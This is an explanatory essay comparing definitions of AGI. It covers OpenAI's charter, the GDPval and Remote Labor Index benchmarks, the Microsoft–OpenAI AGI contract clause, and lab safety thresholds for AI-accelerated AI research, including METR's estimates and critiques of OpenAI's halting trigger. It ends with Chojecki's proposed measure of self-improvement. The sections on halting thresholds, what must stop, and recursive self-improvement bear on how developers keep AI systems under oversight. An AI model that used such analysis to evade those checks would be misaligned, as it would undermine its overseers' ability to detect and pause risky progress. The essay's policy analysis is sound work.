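Governments already publish figures on who does what work and what it pays, and these can help check this definition. But its wording leaves several choices open, and the same AI system can meet or miss the definition depending on those choices.

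### What the charter leaves open

"Work" can mean tasks or whole jobs. Suppose every job consists of ten equally valuable tasks, and AI does nine of them better than people. AI then outperforms people at 90% of tasks but can't take over a single job, because each job still needs a person for the tenth task.

Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was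 69 years later. Presumably the word "occupation" reminds people of everything a job involves beyond its obvious tasks.

The survey is now mostly of historical interest, but people still give answers that are hard to reconcile. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about a panel she sat on in New York. About seven of the ten panellists expected AI to be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, but eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra asked about this, some of them retreated to a much weaker definition of AGI, which existing AI more or less meets.

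"Most" is just as ambiguous. It could mean more than half or nearly all, and we could count tasks, hours or wages. The answer also depends on when we measure the value, and OpenAI's wording doesn't specify a year. A few centuries ago most work was farm work. Machines now do the bulk of that, but nobody considers farm machinery close to AGI. People moved on to work that machines couldn't do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, make the same point about people who once did calculations for a living and then retrained for jobs that calculators couldn't do. Work tends to lose its market value once a machine does it cheaply. If the definition refers to whatever people currently earn money for, the work that AI must do to qualify therefore keeps changing.

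The charter doesn't exclude physical work either. If nursing, plumbing and cooking count, even an AI that beats everyone at office work might fall short of "most" until it gets a good robot body. If they don't count, robots are irrelevant. (OpenAI has also used a wording that avoids the problem by not mentioning work at all. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".)

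The most important choice is whether a definition requires AI to be able to do the work or to be doing it already. "Outperform" suggests ability. Todd reads the definition as requiring that you would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job, which also depends on price and trust. Actual employment would come later still. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. AI will meet a definition based on actual employment long after it has the ability, but a definition based on ability alone requires testing, which brings back test scores.

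### The case for letting customers judge

The best argument for economic definitions is that employers and customers lose money when they misjudge AI. If a firm replaces its bookkeeper with software that gets one invoice in ten wrong, it will probably want the bookkeeper back, even though the software would score 90% on a benchmark. Employers reward people for being reliable, making sense of vague instructions and noticing their own mistakes, which most tests hardly measure. A developer can also raise a model's test score by training it on the test, but it is much harder to fool thousands of paying customers for years.

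Wages also provide the weights that definitions by mental ability lack, so nobody has to decide whether hearing deserves as many points as mathematics. An AI's abilities don't have to divide up the way human ones do, as long as the work gets done.

Prices measure some things badly. Childcare counts as work only when someone is paid for it, and pay depends on how scarce a skill is as well as on how much good it does. A more serious problem for safety policy is that the most dangerous abilities may not be the ones that most jobs need. An AI that could automate AI research or break into power stations would matter a great deal even if it couldn't run a shop.

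### Two measures built from paid work

GDPval is OpenAI's attempt to measure AI's ability to do valuable work before employers adopt it widely. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From the occupations in these sectors where at least 60% of the work is digital, they chose the 44 with the largest total pay, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually reference files, and a finished piece of work.

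For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by people and by AI. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in October 2025, at 47.6%. This was just short of parity, since ties count and two equally good professionals would each score at least 50% against the other. OpenAI reported a score of 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

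A competitor's model won the first round, which suggests the test was fair. The grading is less reliable. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess which work came from an AI because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, appeared in the same month and gave a very different impression. Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240 of them. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Three evaluators then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

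| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A fully specified task | A whole freelance project |
| Range | 44 mainly digital occupations | 23 categories, including design, video, architecture and games |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What graders decide | Which piece of work is better | Whether a client would accept it |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

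Part of the gap comes from the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. AI agents also did well on the few freelance projects that resembled these, and on some audio and image work. They did badly when they had to check and correct their own visual or audio output. Typical failures included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes and a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next.

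How errors accumulate over a project probably matters as much. If a project has $n$ steps and the AI gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole project right is $p^n$. With ten steps and $p=0.9$, that is only about 35%. A grader comparing two reports can still prefer the one with a small mistake, but some errors make the work unusable to a client. For example, 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files.

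By the same arithmetic, modest gains in per-step reliability can multiply the success rate. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) In the ten-step example, going from 2.5% to 15.8% only requires $p$ to rise from about 0.69 to 0.83, and a further rise to 0.97 would bring the success rate to 74%. Some of the July improvement may be due to the new models running with stronger agent software than the old ones, but the results also predate GPT-6 Astra.

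A score of 100% would also be well above the human level, because each AI deliverable is compared with work that a professional has already finished and, in most cases, sold. A second freelancer hired for the same project wouldn't always match that work.

The Remote Labor Index also shows that results depend on whether "most" refers to projects or dollars. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180).

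Neither measure could establish that AI meets the charter's definition. Both leave out physical work and work that involves talking to other people, and the Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that requires a team. GDPval tasks come with all the context the model needs, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a digital profession.

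### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, giving the example that the model couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit.

Running a vending machine can be a test of general intelligence because it is a small version of running a business. The owner has to choose stock, set prices and keep going for weeks, and early mistakes reduce later profits. Todd adds that the AI of the time coped badly when somebody tried to scam it. He also thought it was worse than almost anyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

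Cotra's explanation was that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, so they could beat experts at one-off tasks and still do worse on long, open-ended projects. She didn't think a better harness would be enough to fix this. Todd adds that even if it would be, we don't have AGI until someone has built the necessary software.

The vending machine example doesn't settle the matter alone, because "most" work allows exceptions. Ball's claim is quite plausible if "work" means well-specified tasks on a computer, given the GDPval results of the time, but very implausible if it means whole projects, because the best agents were completing a few per cent of them. Tests like Todd's, based on whether you would rather hire the AI, support the same conclusion. The charter also requires "highly autonomous" systems, and a system that needs a person to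 specify each task and check the result is not very autonomous, so Cotra had the better reading. However, she didn't find the argument very interesting, and proposed a different milestone, AI that could survive without people.

### The contract that put a price on AGI

For several years, a good deal of money depended on what the charter's definition meant. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract in 2019 that became public in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The charter uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialized systems might qualify under the charter but not under the contract.

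If OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, it could cut off Microsoft's access to the technology. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* says this was meant to keep a world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the article reports, the companies added a category called "Sufficient AGI", under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end if the board determined that OpenAI's AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report in The Information that put those profits at about $100 billion for all the early investors together.

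The number came from the limit that OpenAI had placed on its investors' returns, not from any measure of intelligence. GeekWire reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, with a footnote showing an increase of 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the figure roughly doubles in four years, to about $190 billion. If the threshold rose with it, a system could count as AGI in 2025 while an equally capable one in 2029 would not.

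Profit is a poor measure of ability even with a fixed threshold. Suppose an AI can do $1,000 worth of legal work using $10 of computing. A company with the only such AI could charge $900 and make $890. If three companies have equally good ones, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $10, and almost all the benefit will go to customers. The AI is just as able in both cases. A company can also make $100 billion from phones or oil without any AI.

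OpenAI's finances illustrate this. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the company was running at a loss and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that it was still losing more money than it made in June 2026, and cites an analyst who says it seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's models had improved greatly in the meantime, but so had its competitors'.

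The contract partly allowed for this, since the AI only had to be capable of generating the profits. But then someone has to estimate what it could earn, which means guessing future prices, costs and competition. Microsoft, the company with the most to lose, had to approve the method.

According to The Decoder, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, preferred 10% annual growth in the world economy as the test. This avoids the problem with competition, because growth includes much of the benefit to customers as well as the profits of AI companies. But growth depends on how quickly the rest of the world adopts AI, so it would be a very late sign of what AI can do.

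In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement. Microsoft (2025) announced that an expert panel would check any claim to have reached AGI, but gave no criteria for the panel to use. Less now depended on whether AGI had been reached, since Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on it. The new deal also removed the limit on Microsoft's returns, according to GeekWire, which makes it hard to see what "maximum profits" could still have meant. Even so, the companies stated in February 2026 that the contractual definition hadn't changed.

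The question lost its importance two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment to the contract on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force. Scientific American's description of the contract is therefore out of date. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, the published terms didn't make Microsoft's licence or OpenAI's payments depend on whether that was true.

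## Definitions by how much AI speeds up AI research

While Microsoft and OpenAI were removing AGI from their contract, AI companies were tying their safety policies to a narrower ability. They track how much AI speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development if the speedup is large enough.

The reason to single out this ability is that the others would probably follow from it. A system that can't run a vending machine may still be good at designing and training its successor. If the successor is even better at this, the missing abilities could quickly arrive one after another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, gives the related reason that if AI research accelerates a lot, new capabilities and risks could appear faster than the company can find and deal with them.

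Developers are also well placed to observe this ability because they do the research themselves. They know how long the last model took to build, and they can watch their staff work. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it takes direct evidence from inside the companies. The speedup can also be of any size, such as 1.2 times or 12 times the old pace, and human ability doesn't set an upper limit.

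I wouldn't take it for granted, though, that the other abilities would follow.

Much of AI research is computer work whose results software can score within days, and AI has improved fastest at this kind of work. Faster progress might therefore make AI ever better at programming and mathematics without making it good at management. A faster pace is also different from recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. A laboratory that permanently works twice as fast gains a large lead, but its progress doesn't keep accelerating. A faster pace doesn't necessarily mean more capability per unit of resources either, since a company can also buy speed with more computing.

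### The thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version has two levels for AI research, "High" and "Critical", and a model can reach Critical by either of two routes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds of their own. (Google DeepMind's are those in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.)

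| Threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, "leading indicator" | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist |
| OpenAI, Critical, "lagging indicator" | The model causes a generation of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months |
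| Anthropic, early warning | AI makes overall AI progress twice as fast |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI requires stricter security controls at the High level and halts further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its example of the lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks.

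Some of these thresholds are defined by what an AI can do, and others by its effect on the pace of research. OpenAI could identify a superhuman research scientist by testing it before it had done any real research, whereas a fivefold pace can be observed only after it has begun. The charter left the same choice open for economic work, between being able to do the work and already doing it.

*Path to Astra* announced OpenAI's first Critical rating, which GPT-6 Astra received for cybersecurity rather than AI research. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* reported that OpenAI now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Giving every researcher such an intern sounds much like the High level. The intern is clearly short of a superhuman research scientist,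 because people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### From faster work to faster progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made it popular to describe such milestones by the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than without it. A speed-up of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The figure counts only progress from better algorithms, because adding computing power depends on chips and buildings. An accompanying forecast linked a speed-up of about 5 to a superhuman coder and one of about 25 to a superhuman AI researcher.

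Making part of the work faster has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share $p$ of it $s$ times faster. The rest still takes $1-p$, and the faster part now takes $p/s$, so

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If AI makes the tasks that take 80% of a project's time ten times faster, the project takes $0.2+0.08=0.28$ of its original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if those tasks took no time at all, the other 20% would limit the speed-up to 5. OpenAI's fivefold pace therefore requires AI to speed up tasks that take at least 80% of the original time.

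| Share of the time that AI shortens | That part goes 2 times faster | That part goes 10 times faster | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, one step after another, but in practice they adapt. If programming takes much less time but computing power stays scarce, they can put more effort into getting the most out of each experiment, and the speed-up may be larger than the formula predicts. It may also be smaller, because checking an AI's work takes extra time.

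Estimates differ widely on how much faster people must work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff were about four times as productive with its model Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of everyone's work would be enough. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's later timelines model at around eightfold.

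The bottleneck formula makes this disagreement look smaller. For a total speed-up of 2, the required gain is 5 if AI can shorten 62.5% of the time ($p=62.5\%$), 8 if it can shorten 57%, and 40 if it can shorten 51%. Near the limit, a difference of about 11 percentage points in $p$ therefore changes the required gain by a factor of eight. Nobody knows $p$ to within 11 points, so a company can't reliably infer the pace of progress from its employees' productivity.

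### Why completed tasks are not a speed-up

In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users.

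An agent's success rate is only loosely connected to how much it speeds up work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes one hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of 46%, the expected time is $1+0.54\times3\approx2.6$ hours, a speed-up of only about 1.15. At 79% the speed-up is about 1.8. At 25% the expected time is 3.25 hours, so using the agent slows the researcher down.

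Real researchers can do something else while an agent works, so the saving may be larger than in the example. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But researchers also choose what to delegate. If they learn to give agents only the tasks that agents do well, the success rate rises even though the agents are no better. OpenAI warned that its figures don't separate this effect from real improvement.

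The tasks may also be worth less than the time they would take by hand. A researcher who can get a chart in a minute might ask for twenty when two would have been enough. Making twenty by hand might take ten hours, but nobody would have spent that long on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, therefore distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, and has shown that they can differ substantially.

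Measuring the speedup by the amount of code produced has the same weakness. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered a team that spends half its time on coding and needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, the team could at most double its useful output. If such a team produces eight times as much code, most of the extra code must be less useful than the old code.

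OpenAI made a similar point about the whole research process in its September report. The tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit progress, as does computing power. OpenAI concluded that overall progress would probably increase more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

One of OpenAI's survey questions comes closer to measuring value. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. But the question was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it found that a similar staff survey had too small a sample and questions that were too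 coarse, and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

An experiment would be better evidence, but METR (2026) considers it very difficult to accurately compare researchers' productivity with and without AI. When METR repeated an earlier experiment on programmers, the spread of AI skewed which programmers and tasks ended up in the study, presumably because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

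### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace

Another approach is to ignore the tasks and look at how quickly the models improve. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up research, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

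METR then made its own estimate, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying data about Anthropic's released and unreleased models, its computing and its staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

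These figures compare Anthropic's pace with its own past, while the definition of a research speed-up compares it with the pace without AI assistance. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.18. The speed-up due to AI is then $1.9/1.18\approx1.6$, or a little more, since the historical rate already included some help from AI. Anthropic could therefore be near a factor of 2 on the first comparison and still be well below it on the second.

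A second measure from Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with a doubling. The Rundown AI reports that by August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. Even if that 26% took no time, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only about 1.35. Any further speed-up would have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, and that help may well be substantial.

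In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check this judgement. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

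Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the doubling several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and adds that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can improve itself without people. The doubling refers to the overall pace of AI progress, while the scenario's speed-up covers only algorithms. If half of AI progress normally comes from algorithms and half from more computing, and computing grows as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the overall pace to double. METR's estimate would then put Anthropic even further ahead of the scenario. The extrapolation is much weaker than the comparison, since it extends a single change of uncertain size. However, METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year and found no obvious ones.

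### The criticism of OpenAI's threshold

In May 2026 the post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objected that the Critical level comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached it. The threshold requires a fivefold pace sustained for several months, and the post estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it is met.

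The result depends on how long "several months" is. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would produce 15 months of progress, six months would produce two and a half years, and nine months almost four years. The post's estimate of three years is therefore slightly high for six months, but this calculation leaves out progress made before the pace reached five times the 2024 level. If the pace had climbed steadily from one to five times that level over the previous year, that year would have added another three years' worth, so the post's estimate is more likely too low than too high.

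The word "generational" makes the measurement almost as ambiguous. OpenAI's example of four weeks implies that the step from o1 to o3 originally took about 20. That fits the 19 weeks between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025. But OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, 14 weeks before it announced o3 and 31 weeks before it released o3, so one fifth of the original time could be anywhere from about three to six weeks. The steps between later models also vary in size, and OpenAI hasn't specified how to decide whether two steps are equivalent.

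The 2024 baseline isn't steady. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. A model that reached five times the pace before April would therefore reach only about 2.6 times the pace after it.

The superhuman research scientist is meant to serve as an earlier warning, but OpenAI's framework contains no test for one. "Superhuman" is also ambiguous, because it could mean better than the average researcher, the best researcher or a whole team. An agent might design experiments better than anyone but be worse than most people at choosing which question to study.

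OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to the May post, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outside evaluation is possible for self-improvement too, although the public can't verify much of the evidence.

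The best defence of OpenAI's wording is that short-term measurements of pace are very unreliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the release of Claude Mythos Preview, reports two estimates by Anthropic of how much faster its models' ECI scores had begun to rise. The pace had increased by a factor of 1.86 if the change is dated to the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it is dated to the next model, Opus 4.6. A company that had to stop whenever such a figure came near five might stop because of one unusually good model, and waiting several months guards against this.

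A lower threshold for halting development could also have taken effect too early. If Anthropic's early warning had required it to stop development, it might have had to do so in July 2026, when both Anthropic and METR considered the risk of catastrophe low. A twofold speedup makes sense as a signal to look more closely, and OpenAI can reasonably set a higher figure for halting development.

But this defence only justifies waiting for better evidence, not continuing at full speed in the meantime. OpenAI could pause when it first had a credible estimate of a fivefold pace, and resume if later measurements showed the estimate was wrong. A false alarm would delay work by a few weeks. If the company kept working at five times the old pace while it waited, each month would add five months' worth of progress for its safeguards to catch up with.

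The May post proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body finds that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two months. METR already publishes this kind of measurement, called a time horizon, so this trigger would be much more precise. But it would also bring back the weaknesses of test scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which was already near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, roughly 20 times as long.

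Any of these triggers also needs a clear account of what has to stop. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but OpenAI's researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, so the total hardly changed. If OpenAI halted one model because it sped up research too much, researchers could likewise move the agents and computing behind the speed-up to work on another model.

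## A formal measure of self-improvement

A company can see that its research has sped up without knowing whether each improvement makes the next one easier. The idea that improvements might build on each other in this way is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

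Good's definition therefore already includes a machine's ability to improve on itself. But it gives no way to check for this ability, and his argument doesn't rule out diminishing returns. A machine might design a successor twice as good, which might then manage only a 10% improvement, and so on until progress almost stops. Good seems to have expected that improvement would continue to take little effort. In 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. He was guessing how much improvement a given effort produces, which researchers are still trying to measure.

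### Ten scores and a slope

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to make self-improvement measurable for a single AI agent. (The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract.) He starts with ten capability axes:

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | How many actions the agent takes without interruption |
| Generality | The share of task families in which it does well enough |
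| Planning | The length of the chains of dependent steps it completes |
| Memory | How well it keeps and retrieves facts over days |
| Tool economy | How many kinds of tool it can use, even after their interfaces change |
| Self-revision | How much it gains from changes it makes to itself |
| Coordination | How much better several agents do than one on the same budget |
| Embodiment | A robot's reliability and safety, and how well simulations predict its behaviour |
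| World model | The accuracy of the probabilities it gives |
| Economic throughput | Tasks completed to a set standard per dollar |

Each axis runs from 0, usually the performance of a strong existing system, to 1, usually that of a team of experts or the highest score the tests allow. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. The overall index $C$ is a weighted geometric mean of the ten scores. Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment has 0.5, and the other eight axes have 1 each.

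The self-improvement coefficient is the gain in this index per unit of resources spent:

$$\kappa=\frac{dC}{dR}.$$

$R$ is the total cost of computing, paid services and staff time since measurement began, converted into one unit. If an agent's index rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while it uses $10,000 of resources, its average coefficient is 0.006 per $1,000. Chojecki divides by resources because dividing by time would make an agent look better at improving itself whenever its owner spent money faster.

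An index can also rise because the agent has adapted to one fixed set of tests. Chojecki therefore adds two requirements that he calls closures. For *maintenance closure*, the agent has to keep most of its performance without human repairs as websites and software libraries change. For *expansion closure*, it has to find and install a new kind of tool and get significantly better at tasks that need it. The gain has to disappear when the auditors disable the tool.

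The levels combine these measurements. The main requirements are:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 0, fixed automation | Follows scripts almost without interruption, but fails after minor changes |
| 1, agent | Uses at least three tools with 60% success under mild changes; no self-revision |
| 2, self-improving AI | $\kappa$ above zero for a week in at least one domain; keeps 80% of its index for a week without repairs |
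| 3, "baby AGI" | $\kappa$ above a set threshold in several domains; expansion closure; remembers a project for 30 days |
| 4, full AGI | Matches human professionals in every task family; $\kappa$ stays above the threshold; sustains both closures; costs no more than expert teams |
| 5, superintelligence | Clearly beats teams of experts across the task families, while its improvement mostly doesn't slow down |

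This definition has an advantage over those based on mental ability or paid work because it includes change over time. Two agents with the same index can have very different coefficients, and the one that improves faster may deserve more attention.

### How much credit the agent gets

Chojecki's most careful procedure is for scoring self-revision. In his example, an agent builds itself a new index for searching documents, and its precision on a retrieval test rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Over the same period, a frozen control rises from 0.78 to 0.80. Because the control gained 0.02 without any revision, only 0.04 of the agent's 0.06 gain counts as the effect of the new index.

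Chojecki then multiplies this by an autonomy factor, which depends on how much of the proposing, implementing and checking the agent did itself. Here people gave only minimal approval, so the factor is 0.9 and the credit is $0.9\times0.04=0.036$. He adds up such credits over a reporting period and divides the total by a target gain. This change alone gives a raw self-revision score of 0.36 with his target of 0.10, and would give 0.18 with a target of 0.20.

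The coefficient has no such correction. It uses the whole index and the total spending, regardless of who caused the gain. If engineers rewrite the agent's memory system by hand and the index rises by 0.06, the agent has a positive coefficient even if it contributed nothing. Chojecki describes $R$ as "agent-initiated" resources and recommends accounting for human work separately, but this can inflate the coefficient further. If $4,000 of the $10,000 in the earlier example paid for engineers, leaving it out raises the coefficient from 0.006 to 0.01 per $1,000, unless somebody also removes the engineers' share of the gain.

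A better solution is to let the agent train without human intervention, so that any improvement is clearly its own. In a follow-up, *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025), Chojecki proposes giving the agent a fixed computing budget, for instance enough to process a billion tokens (pieces of text), while it trains against itself. The coefficient is the agent's gain divided by this budget. To count as a candidate for AGI, the agent would have to improve in every area, not only in mathematics.

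### Trouble at both ends of the index

Since $C$ can't exceed 1, an agent at 0.9 can gain at most another 0.1, no matter how many resources it uses. Its coefficient must eventually shrink towards zero, even if its real ability keeps growing at the same rate.

Chojecki acknowledges this and suggests stretching the upper end of the scale. One option is to replace $C$ with the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 then counts for 3.7 times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55. The other is to use $-\ln(1-C)$, whose increase depends on the fraction of the remaining shortfall that the agent removes.

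The choice of formula can determine whether improvement appears to speed up. Suppose a score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and then to 0.83, with the same spending on each step. The second step is smaller than the first on the original scale (0.13 against 0.20) and in log odds (0.74 against 0.85), but larger with the other formula (0.57 against 0.51). Level 5 requires that improvement isn't slowing in at least 80% of task families, so an agent could pass or fail depending on which formula the auditors pick.

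Neither formula measures performance above the upper limit of an axis. If 1 stands for the performance of a team of experts, a system slightly better than the team and one a thousand times better both score 1. Chojecki's level 5 therefore needs a separate comparison with expert teams.

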